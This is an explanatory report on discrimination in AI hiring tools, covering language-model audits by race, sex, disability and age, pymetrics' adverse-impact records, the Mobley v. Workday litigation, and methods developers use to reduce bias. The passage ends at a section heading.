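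The models' average penalty of 6% for disabled candidates is small compared with the one human employers impose. A meta-analysis that Wang and colleagues cite found that disabled applicants got 41% fewer positive responses in correspondence studies, though a model picking one candidate from a pair is not quite the same as an employer calling an applicant back. The models' penalty was larger for candidates without work experience (about 11%) than for those with it (about 7%).

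### Black men and Black women

An audit that compares all Black names with all white names can miss opposite effects for men and women. In a study summarised in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An, Huang, Lin and Tai generated about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned qualifications and names, and had five models score them from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

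GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points and white women 0.22 points higher than white men, but Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. The bias would raise Black women's chances by 1.7 percentage points and white women's by 1.4, and lower Black men's by 1.4. Averaged over men and women, Black candidates scored only about 0.07 points below white candidates, so an audit of race alone would have found almost no bias.

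Wilson and Caliskan also found the worst results for Black men. Wang and colleagues, however, found that combinations of race, sex and disability had no effect beyond the sum of the separate effects, and that Black men were slightly ahead of white men. The models they tested are mostly newer than those An and co-authors tested, but the audits also differ in almost every other respect.

### Why the audits disagree

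The results for GPT-3.5 depend heavily on the test. In the third audit in the table, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, changed the names and pronouns, and had eight models rate each applicant from 1 to 5.

| Audit of GPT-3.5 | Form of answer | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
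| Gao and colleagues | Yes or no | Men favoured | White names favoured |
| An and co-authors, in VoxDev | Score from 0 to 100 | Women favoured | Black men behind white men, Black women ahead of white women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Women favoured | Black, Hispanic and Asian names favoured |

The teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and their CVs and prompts differed. Still, two of the three audits found no general preference for white men, so the evidence that models from 2023 favoured them is weaker than Gao and colleagues' result suggests. A further audit, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), found that GPT-3.5 and other models of that period, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, were on average 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV. The preference for women therefore probably predates the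 models in which Gao and colleagues first observed it.

#### The type of model

The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested were adapted from a text predictor, mainly to search documents rather than to act as assistants, so they may have missed much of the post-training that seems to make models favour Black and female candidates. Missing post-training can't be the whole explanation, because the models that Wang and colleagues tested before post-training did not favour white men either.

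A model's size may also affect which groups it favours. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested six small models that run on an ordinary computer and found lower scores for women and non-white candidates under some conditions. This is the clearest disagreement among the recent audits, but the task could also explain it. The models judged how well a vacancy suited a person, as a job board does when it recommends openings, rather than whether an employer should interview them.

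#### Names and stated traits

A name conveys more than race or sex. It also differs from other names in how common it is, and it may suggest the person's age or social class. A statement such as "Race: Black" removes this ambiguity, but few real CVs contain one. It also makes the purpose of the test more obvious, and a model may respond with whatever it learned about discrimination in post-training. But Kitahara and Yamaguchi also used stated traits, and found that the explicit label was the main cause of the lower scores. So stating a trait can make an effect larger without determining which group it favours.

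Adding any name to a CV can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* compared CVs with names to the same CVs without one. A Gemini model rated a weak application for a fraud-related job lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. A Claude model rated a strong application for an HR job higher when it had a man's or a woman's name. An audit that only compares groups with each other would miss these effects because they apply to every group.

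#### The form of the answer

A score can reveal a difference of half a point, but a yes-or-no answer changes only if the difference moves a candidate across the model's implicit threshold. Roy and colleagues found that the yes-or-no decisions of four recent models corresponded best to score cut-offs between 53 and 73. An audit will find little bias in yes-or-no answers if most of its candidates are far above or below the model's cut-off. A forced choice between two CVs has no threshold, so a slight preference can decide between closely matched candidates.

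Which group a model favours also depends on what it is asked. Most of the models that Gerszberg and her co-authors tested were more willing to hire women and rated them as better qualified, but offered them lower pay than men with the same CV. The pay gap was less than 3 cents per dollar overall, and the largest was 11 cents, for one model in consulting. Someone who audited only the hiring recommendations would have concluded that these models simply favoured women.

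#### The prompt and the job advertisement

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran a simple test, and models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no bias. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture taken from the careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates, even though every prompt told the models not to discriminate. The simple tests used in many audits may therefore underestimate how much models favour these groups in practice.

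Kitahara and Yamaguchi also changed the context but found gaps in the opposite direction. Women scored lower for vacancies with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", and words such as "supportive" partly reversed this. The job titles also differed, for example Regional Director or Patient Care Coordinator, so the type of job may have affected the scores as well as the wording. In the race comparison, the titles were the same in both versions, and non-white candidates scored much lower when the advertisement asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a "polished professional style". An employer that uses such phrases can't assume that its tool will behave as it did in an audit with neutral text.

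#### The length of the CV

A name has more influence when a CV contains little else. Wilson and Caliskan repeated their tests with CVs that consisted only of a name and a job title. The share of tests with a significant difference between men and women rose from 63% to 85%, and all of the increase came from tests that favoured women. The share with a significant difference by race barely changed, but White names were favoured in 63% of tests, down from 85%, and Black names in 33%, up from 9%. Results from short, invented profiles may therefore not apply to full CVs, and vice versa.

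#### The country

Most audits use American names and categories. Roy and colleagues looked for caste bias in India by adding surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the constitution protects, to CVs for Indian jobs. They found no overall difference in scores or shortlisting between these and other surnames, but individual scores sometimes differed widely. After they removed two qualifications from a CV for an IT job, one model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Other differences went the opposite way, so a person could lose a place because of a surname even though neither group was at a disadvantage on average.

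The same study found little or no bias linked to US surnames. Names also had little or no effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's recent rankings. The newest models may be close to neutral when an audit changes only the name, but too few studies have tested them to be sure.

### Bias that a change of name doesn't reveal

A model can also associate group membership with ability without showing it in its answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) identified a pattern in the internal numbers of three small models that corresponds to how competent a person seems. To test whether the pattern influences decisions, they strengthened or weakened it while the models judged applicants for an IT job. Gemma-2-2B recommended hiring 50% of applicants normally, 75% with the pattern strengthened and 25% with it weakened.

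The researchers then told the models the sex, race or income of a person asking a work-related question. These details changed the strength of the pattern more often than they changed the difficulty of the language in the answer. The evidence is weaker for race and sex than for income, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the differences for race and sex were significant. It does suggest that a model that passes an audit might still discriminate if a different prompt gives the pattern more influence.

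A paired audit also can't predict an employer's selection rates. Gaebler and colleagues had 801 real applications, so they could compare the results of a paired audit with selection rates for the original applications. In the audit, the models generally rated women and members of racial minorities higher. But in the original applications, the racial gap in GPT-3.5's selections depended on the cut-off. If the district advanced only applicants with the top rating of 5, it would select Black and Hispanic applicants at a higher rate than white applicants. If it also accepted a 4, white applicants would have the higher rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates would be nearly equal. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few applicants.

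Removing names and pronouns from the applications had little effect on those selection rates, and the models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately from the rest of the text. Karvonen and Marks showed that such clues can influence decisions. They took CVs without names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models' decisions differed between the two, but their written reasons sounded neutral. An audit that only changes names would miss this difference, as it would miss the career gaps in the insurer's applications.

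In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of their paper, Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the higher ratings for women and minorities come from post-training meant to correct bias. Such a correction may not equalise selection rates. Suppose that, without any effect of names, women's scores would average 0.2 standard deviations below men's because more women have career gaps, and that the model adds 0.05 standard deviations for a woman's name. A paired audit would report a bias in favour of women, but a cut-off that passes 10% of men would pass only 7.6% of women, an impact ratio of 0.76.

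## What do tools in real use do to the mix of people selected?

Researchers need a tool's decisions on real applicants to learn whom it selects, but vendors rarely share those decisions. One exception is pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments, which gave Bommasani and colleagues its records from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement let the company remove confidential information from the paper but not veto its findings.

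The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The models compare how applicants play online games with how current staff play them. On average, they recommended 58% of applicants.

### Pooled results and single positions

Pymetrics had already published an analysis of its own selection rates and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the applications. But US guidelines apply the standard to each job separately, so the researchers repeated the calculation for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race.

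| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) | 6 (0.80%) | 4 (0.46%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |

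The pooled ratios are all well above four-fifths, but about one position in ten shows adverse impact on Black applicants. To see how both can be true, suppose the insurer uses one vendor's models for two jobs.

| Position | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | 300 of 500 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Data analyst | 300 of 500 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
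| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.83 |

The model for data analysts fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 3.7). Adding the claims handlers shrinks the gap enough for the total to pass the rule.

Pooling results across jobs can even reverse a gap. Suppose the model for one job recommends 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and the model for a second job recommends 40% and 30%. In both jobs, group B's rate is 0.75 times group A's. If four fifths of group B apply for the first job, four fifths of group A apply for the second, and the rest of each group apply for the other job, the pooled rates are 48% for group A and 54% for group B, so group B appears to have the advantage.

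Black applicants sent 25.87% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have succeeded, about 7% of all the applications Black people submitted. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or about 4%.

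The same gap reaches statistical significance more easily in positions with many applicants, which may partly explain why a tenth of the positions account for a quarter of the applications. The researchers tightened the threshold for significance because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms. Without that correction, 17.6% of the positions tested show adverse impact on Black applicants and 8.5% on Asian applicants.

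The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions but only 2 of 64 sales positions, although many positions had no occupation recorded. Adverse impact was much less common by sex than by race, affecting women in 1.75% of positions and men in 0.1%. Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions where the models had an adverse impact on Black women. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 26% for all Black applicants, because Black women were compared with the most selected of several combinations of race and sex, which is a stricter test.

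These gaps occurred even though the models did not use names or CVs and pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before use (the next section describes how). One possible reason is that a position's applicants differ from the people on whom the company tested the model.

The result of an audit can therefore depend on how the auditor combines the data. New York City's official guidance for bias audits describes a vendor that gives its auditor historical data from several employers, and the worked example appears to merge the data. An audit of pymetrics by race that merged data in this way would have found every ratio above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure each position separately.

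#### What the records leave out

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so many positions had too few known members of a group to test. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result. They are probably right about the number of positions affected, but the gaps themselves could be larger or smaller than measured if people who state their race differ from those who don't. Many of the jobs were also outside the United States, so the four-fifths rule doesn't apply to them. London was the most common city among the applicants.

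The records don't include how well anyone later did the job, so nobody can use them to calculate parity conditional on qualifications. They also don't show what recruiters would have decided without the tool, so an impact ratio of 0.7 for a position could be better or worse than the employer's previous practice.

### Repeated rejection by one vendor's models

About 534,000 people applied to more than one position that used pymetrics. If the vendor's models score people in similar ways, applicants who fail with one model will tend to fail with the others too. Researchers call this reliance on the same or similar algorithms an algorithmic monoculture.

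To measure the effect, Bommasani and colleagues compared the share of applicants rejected everywhere with a baseline of independent decisions. If the positions a person applied to recommend shares s₁, s₂, … sₖ of their applicants, the baseline is

P(rejected by all k) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

For three positions that recommend 60%, 50% and 50% of applicants, this is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. It equals the rate at which three different people, one applying to each position, would all fail.

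For every number of applications, the share of people who got no recommendation was higher than independent decisions would produce. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got none, compared with about 3% expected from independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 42%. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. This last figure is widely quoted, but it represents only about 20 of the 522 people who made exactly ten applications.

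Part of the explanation is that Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so poor results counted against every application the person made during that time. Also, 42 of the models served positions at more than one employer. Someone who applied to two positions that shared a model, using the same game results, got the same score for both.

An excess over the baseline does not necessarily mean the games are in error, because if they measure something that most jobs need, people who lack it should fail more often than they would by chance. Bommasani and colleagues checked whether ordinary hiring has the same pattern, using the callbacks that Kline, Rose and Walters had collected from 108 large US companies. In that data, repeated rejections closely matched the baseline.

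This comparison is weaker than it looks. Kline and his co-authors wrote their CVs to be equally appealing, and Bommasani and colleagues treated CVs with the same name and certain other details, but different addresses, as one person. Employers had little reason to agree on which of these invented people to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, and human recruiters would presumably reject some of them repeatedly too. The data show that pymetrics' models agreed with each other, but not that they agreed more than human recruiters would have about the same people.

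Applying to more positions lowered the risk of being rejected everywhere. In a simulation, pymetrics ran 939 of its past applicants through 495 models, and each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. Real applicants apply to far fewer positions. When the researchers drew models at random from those each person might plausibly have encountered, an applicant needed 25 applications to push the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets the application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

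#### Do shared tools put more people out of work?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared tools exclude more people from work. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs, and each employer in turn hires the person it ranks highest among those still available. Ten people are left without a job whether the employers share one ranking or use 90 different ones. Someone the first employer passes over may be the second employer's top remaining choice, because the first employer's favourite has already been hired. They add that passing a screen is of little use to an applicant who then doesn't get the job.

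They also argue that sharing one tool can raise or lower the risk of excluding a whole group. If every available tool ranked one group or another last, a shared tool would be certain to exclude a group, while a mix of tools might let somebody from each group get hired. If no tool ranked a whole group last, a shared tool couldn't exclude one, but a mix of tools still could, since a person can come second in every ranking and get no job. Investigators may also find it easier to detect and correct discrimination when many employers use the same tool.

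The argument refutes the claim that shared tools must raise unemployment, but it is less informative about how long the same people go without work. If the 100 people compete again every year, one unchanging ranking leaves the same ten jobless, whereas varied rankings spread the joblessness across more people. In reply to a related point about chances, Hedden and Raghavan say that firms regularly change their algorithms. That would help, though pymetrics applicants were tied to one set of game results for most of a year. They more readily accept the objection that several equally good algorithms together use more information than one, and that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over uncertain ones. Combining the algorithms into one could solve this, but Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether that is feasible.

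#### Agreement between language models

Employers that buy from different vendors may still make similar decisions if language models from different developers share the same biases. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested this with ten open models from ten developers, each before and after post-training. The models chose between two candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a Black or white man or woman, aged 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. They ran every comparison 20 times and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

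Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about qualifications. Skills, job titles and degrees explained 9.3% of the variation in the models' choices before post-training and 16.5% after it, while race, sex and age together explained about 1.5% in both cases.

Age was the main source of inequality between groups, so audits that vary only race and sex would miss it. Post-training lowered older candidates' chance of being chosen by 3.6 percentage points on average, with declines in eight of the ten models. After post-training, 20.1% of older candidates were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones.

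The 17.3% does not estimate how many people would be shut out of work, because each excluded candidate lost to the same rival for the same vacancy, and one of the two always has to lose. If ten models chose at random, at least nine would reject any given candidate about 1% of the time. If they all agreed perfectly, about half the candidates would count as excluded, even if the better one won every time. The gap between older and younger candidates is more informative, because the qualifications in each comparison stayed the same. The experiment used short structured profiles and models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the gap may be a different size in commercial tools.

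### Field experiments that compare tools with people

An experiment can supply the comparison missing from the pymetrics records by randomly assigning applicants to a tool or a person. Cowgill's experiment with software engineers did this, but it has no published figures by sex or race. Economists have since run larger experiments and looked more closely at applicants' own behaviour.

#### Who finishes an application

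Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, ran two field experiments on recruitment in technology, where men are the majority. In the first, which studied applicants, using AI narrowed the gap between the rates at which men and women completed their applications, according to the economists' summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Might AI boost gender diversity?* (2023). A survey suggested that this was because women expected less bias from AI than from human evaluators.

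The impact ratio doesn't measure this effect. Suppose 600 men and 400 women complete an application when people will assess it, and the employer selects 10% of each group, or 60 men and 40 women. If AI will assess it instead and 500 women complete it, the same selection rates produce 60 men and 50 women. The impact ratio is 1.0 in both cases. The tool would have to select only 8% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.8, for the number of women selected to fall back to 40. Avery and her co-authors similarly conclude from their own data that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women to leave the employer with less gender diversity than it had without AI.

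However, the benefit depends on what applicants believe about AI. It could shrink or reverse if women came to expect worse treatment from AI, and people in other groups may have different expectations.

In the second experiment, 500 people who worked in technology assessed the applications. Sapia.ai, a vendor with a commercial interest in the result, describes the design in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*. Evaluators who saw the applicant's gender chose significantly more men. Those who didn't see it chose men and women equally, as did those who saw both the gender and an AI score.

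The score therefore removed the gap, but so did hiding the applicant's gender, which is cheaper and needs no model. Hiding gender is harder in an interview, where a score might be more useful. The result also depends on the score treating women fairly, because evaluators who follow a biased score could introduce a gap.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (March 2026), by the same three economists and Edwin Ip, reports a field experiment on recorded interviews and AI assessment. They attribute the AI's better predictions partly to soft skills and potential that recruiters overlooked. They also found several cognitive biases in the recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's.

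#### Interviews by a voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel, in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different kind of tool, an AI that conducts interviews but doesn't judge them. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), the experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 postings. Applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters then evaluated the interview and a standardised test, and decided whom to hire.

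Marginal Revolution's summary *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that, for the same number of applicants, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human interviews, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. The retention result suggests that the recruiters weren't simply accepting weaker people.

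Jabarian told Chicago Booth that the AI seemed better at drawing out features of speech, such as interactivity, that help to predict a good match. He also said that applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by people. These reports show how fair the interview felt, but not whether women's share of the offers changed. Recruiters who undervalued women could still do so when they evaluated an AI's interview.

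The field experiments are more encouraging than the pymetrics audit, but they mostly measure something different. They compare an employer's results with and without a tool, and their evidence on groups is mainly about sex. The audit also found few problems by sex, but it did find adverse impact by race. A tool could raise the share of women among those selected, compared with human recruiters, and still select Black applicants at a much lower rate than white ones.

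### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known legal test of a hiring tool is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in a federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. Other applicants have joined the case, and their claims now cover race, sex, age and disability. The applicants allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing staff and that the AI therefore reproduces the biases in who already works there. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), Workday disputes this, saying that its tools evaluate qualifications and its customers control who advances.

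One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job advertisement and the application, then rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley's complaint also alleges that Workday's screening tools integrate pymetrics assessments. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday told the court that this component is only a connection to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence at that stage.

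#### What the court has ruled

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but allowed Mobley to amend it. In July 2024 she let the disparate impact claims proceed and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, according to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case. She rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency but found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday's software, which would make Workday answerable for the software's results.

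Lin relied on the number of rejections and their timing. One had arrived outside business hours, less than an hour after Mobley applied. At that stage a plaintiff needs only a plausible account, and a long run of rejections is weaker as proof. The plaintiffs say that employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had a 1 in 13 chance of an offer, fewer than one in 2,000 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But some applicants and vacancies have far lower odds than average, with or without AI, so a long run of rejections can't by itself show what caused it.

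In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claim together. She reasoned that they all share the question of whether the AI system disadvantages older people, however much weight each employer gives the system's recommendations. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, a product that Workday had acquired. The decision mainly allowed the plaintiffs to notify others, and more than 15,000 people have joined.

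In March 2026, Lin again refused to dismiss the disparate-impact claims, according to *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Mealey's, 2026). In early June, the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so the plaintiffs can't see it.

Later that month, Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. The lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software treats signs such as medical leave as proxies for poor health. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had added it without permission. She also dismissed a theory that Workday was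 liable as an employer for using the tools to hire its own staff. Law360 reports that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants, as opposed to employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law.

#### Where the case stands

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that any AI feature scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation.

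One of Workday's arguments comes close to the comparison that the pymetrics records lacked. The plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday says they reported the same outcomes from both groups, rejection or no reply. If the features caused the rejections, applicants should have done better where the features were off. But this evidence covers only people who joined the lawsuit because employers had rejected them, and it comes from the company they are suing. A proper test would compare selection rates by race, sex and age among all applicants to both groups of employers.

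The pymetrics audit supports the plaintiffs' premise that a vendor's models can have an adverse impact even when overall figures look acceptable. It also supports Workday's point that results differ between positions, which makes a single nationwide class harder to justify. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools put any group at a disadvantage.

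## How far can developers remove the bias by technical means?

Deleting the column for race or sex achieves little, because other inputs carry the same information. Developers can do more by repairing the training data, making fairness one of the goals of training, or adjusting the model's scores afterwards. Each of these methods can narrow a gap between groups in the data a developer already has, but the effect on later applicants is less certain.

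### Repairing the training data

The insurer's recruiters advanced 300 of 1,000 people from group A and 200 of 1,000 from group B, although the groups were equally able. A developer can reweight these records so that some count for more than others during training:

weight = number expected if group made no difference / actual number

If group membership had made no difference, recruiters would have advanced 250 people from each group. Each advanced person from group B therefore gets a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each one from group A gets 250/300, or 0.83. Rejected people get a weight of 0.94 in group B and 1.07 in group A.

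With the skills test and the school district as inputs, the model gives group A an average score of 0.255 and group B 0.246, compared with 0.30 and 0.20 before. But among people who passed the test, it gives those in group A a score of 0.39 and those in group B 0.36. If the insurer fills 500 places from the top of the list, all 500 still go to group A.

The developer can solve this by calculating separate weights for people who passed the test and people who failed it. Everyone who passed then scores 0.375. This works because the test is equally informative about both groups. With real CVs, somebody has to decide which differences between applicants the model should keep.

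*Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) tested a similar fix, adding high-performing members of minorities to the training data until the data showed no adverse impact. The resulting models had only slightly less adverse impact and were less accurate.

### Better data, reminders and advice

A method must also be one that engineers will use correctly. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) gave about 400 machine-learning engineers the same task of predicting people's maths test scores from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. Their programs made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

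The experiment registered in Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's *Biased Programmers?* (2019) randomly assigned engineers to four groups. One group got representative training data. The other three got data with a realistic selection bias, which the registration describes as a sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. Of these three, one got no help, one got a reminder that the data might be biased, and one got the reminder and a jargon-free guide to correcting for biased samples.

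| Help given | Result |
|---|---|
| Representative data | Less bias, and engineers worked longer |
| Reminder | More accurate predictions, but mostly not through less bias |
| Reminder and technical guide | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but most did not follow it |

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with better data also put in more effort and responded more to incentives, which accounted for about a third of the benefit of better data. On average, the programs of engineers who got the guide did worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder, because most engineers didn't follow the guide.

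Cowgill and his co-authors found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased programs. Two men tended to make more similar errors than a man and a woman did, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy. The engineers were predicting maths scores, which are far easier to measure than job performance, and the bootcamp participants had only 1.2 years of work experience on average. A vendor's specialists might make better use of a guide, but an employer can't assume that a correction works just because a method for it exists.

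### Penalties during training, and what they cost

Ordinary training minimises prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for differences between groups:

total = prediction error + λ × (difference between the groups' average scores)²

When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. As the developer raises λ, the gap shrinks and the model becomes less accurate.

Personnel psychologists call this problem the diversity–validity dilemma. Validity here means the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. Reasoning tests predict performance well but often show large score differences between groups, while personality questionnaires show smaller differences but predict less well.

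Suppose the insurer combines a reasoning test with a validity of 0.5 and an uncorrelated questionnaire with a validity of 0.3. Group B averages half a standard deviation lower than group A on the test and the same as group A on the questionnaire. The last column gives the impact ratio if half of group A passes.

| Weight of test : questionnaire | Validity | Gap in standard deviations | Impact ratio |
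|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 3 (best prediction) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Questionnaire only | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |

Equal weights reduce validity by only 3% and remove more than a sixth of the gap. To just pass the four-fifths rule, the insurer needs weights of about 1 : 1.7, which reduce validity by about 12%. The first reductions in the gap sacrifice little validity because many weightings predict almost as well as the best one, and ordinary training does not consider the gap when selecting among them.

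This probably explains much of the success of penalties in recent research. *New strategies for addressing the diversity–validity dilemma with big data* (2023) tested two methods on recorded video interviews from the field. One deleted inputs that widened group differences and weakened the prediction, and the other used a penalty. Both reduced group differences while maintaining validity, but the penalty worked better. Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, compared the penalty with traditional scoring in simulations and six real assessments. In the simulations, the penalty often matched the validity of traditional scoring and consistently carried less risk of adverse impact. The real assessments gave similar results.

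An older alternative, Pareto-optimisation, calculates every combination of validity and diversity in which neither can improve without reducing the other. The employer then chooses among them. Rupp, Song and Strah (2020), in *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off*, examine whether employers could defend the method in court. Speer and colleagues found that Pareto-optimisation balanced the two goals about as well as the penalty. When the model scored individual questions, the penalty did better in very small samples, such as those with fewer than 150 people. The penalty was also faster with many inputs.

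Machine learning removes the part of the trade-off that came from choosing weights without regard to group differences, but not the part that remains when the most informative inputs also differ most between groups. The size of that remaining part depends on how performance is measured. If managers underrate group B, some of the validity lost to a penalty is only accuracy in predicting their prejudiced ratings. But according to the oversampling study, selection tests rarely predict differently for different groups, and when they do, they tend to overestimate how well minorities will perform. That is evidence against treating every gap in scores as a fault of the test, although such comparisons also depend on employers' performance measures.

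### Searching for a model that passes

Many vendors adjust a model's inputs instead of adding a penalty to its training. According to Brookings, they commonly build a model, test it for disparate impact, remove the inputs that contribute to the gap, and build it again. Vendors told clients that this often has only a small effect on accuracy. Bommasani and colleagues report on a study, funded by the vendor pymetrics, in which outside researchers inspected seven of the company's models and found that it had constrained all seven during training to avoid adverse impact. Yet about one position in ten later showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

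A model can pass in development by chance and fail later. Suppose a model's true impact ratio is 0.70, with selection rates of 50% and 35%, and the developer tests it on 200 people from each group. The measured ratio will reach 0.8 about 13% of the time. If the developer builds ten such models and their results are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one will pass. In practice, the developer tests every version on the same people, so the chance is lower, but a developer who keeps the versions that pass is still more likely to keep those that were lucky in the test. Testing the final model on new people would reveal this.

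The applicants may also differ from the people in the vendor's test. Brookings gives the example of a model that has no disparate impact in a city but might have one in a rural area. And if the employer advances only the top tier of applicants, a model that passed at the vendor's cut-off of 0.5 may still have a disparate impact at the employer's higher cut-off.

#### Audits in New York City

For these reasons, somebody has to repeat the test on real applicants. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit every year and publish the impact ratios by race and sex. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age or disability.

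*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8. But employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so those that published nothing may have had no such tool, considered theirs exempt, or broken the law. An employer with a bad result also has a motive to decide that the law doesn't apply. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about the tools that most employers use. Audits that pool several positions can also hide adverse impact, as the pymetrics records showed.

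### Re-ranking the finished list

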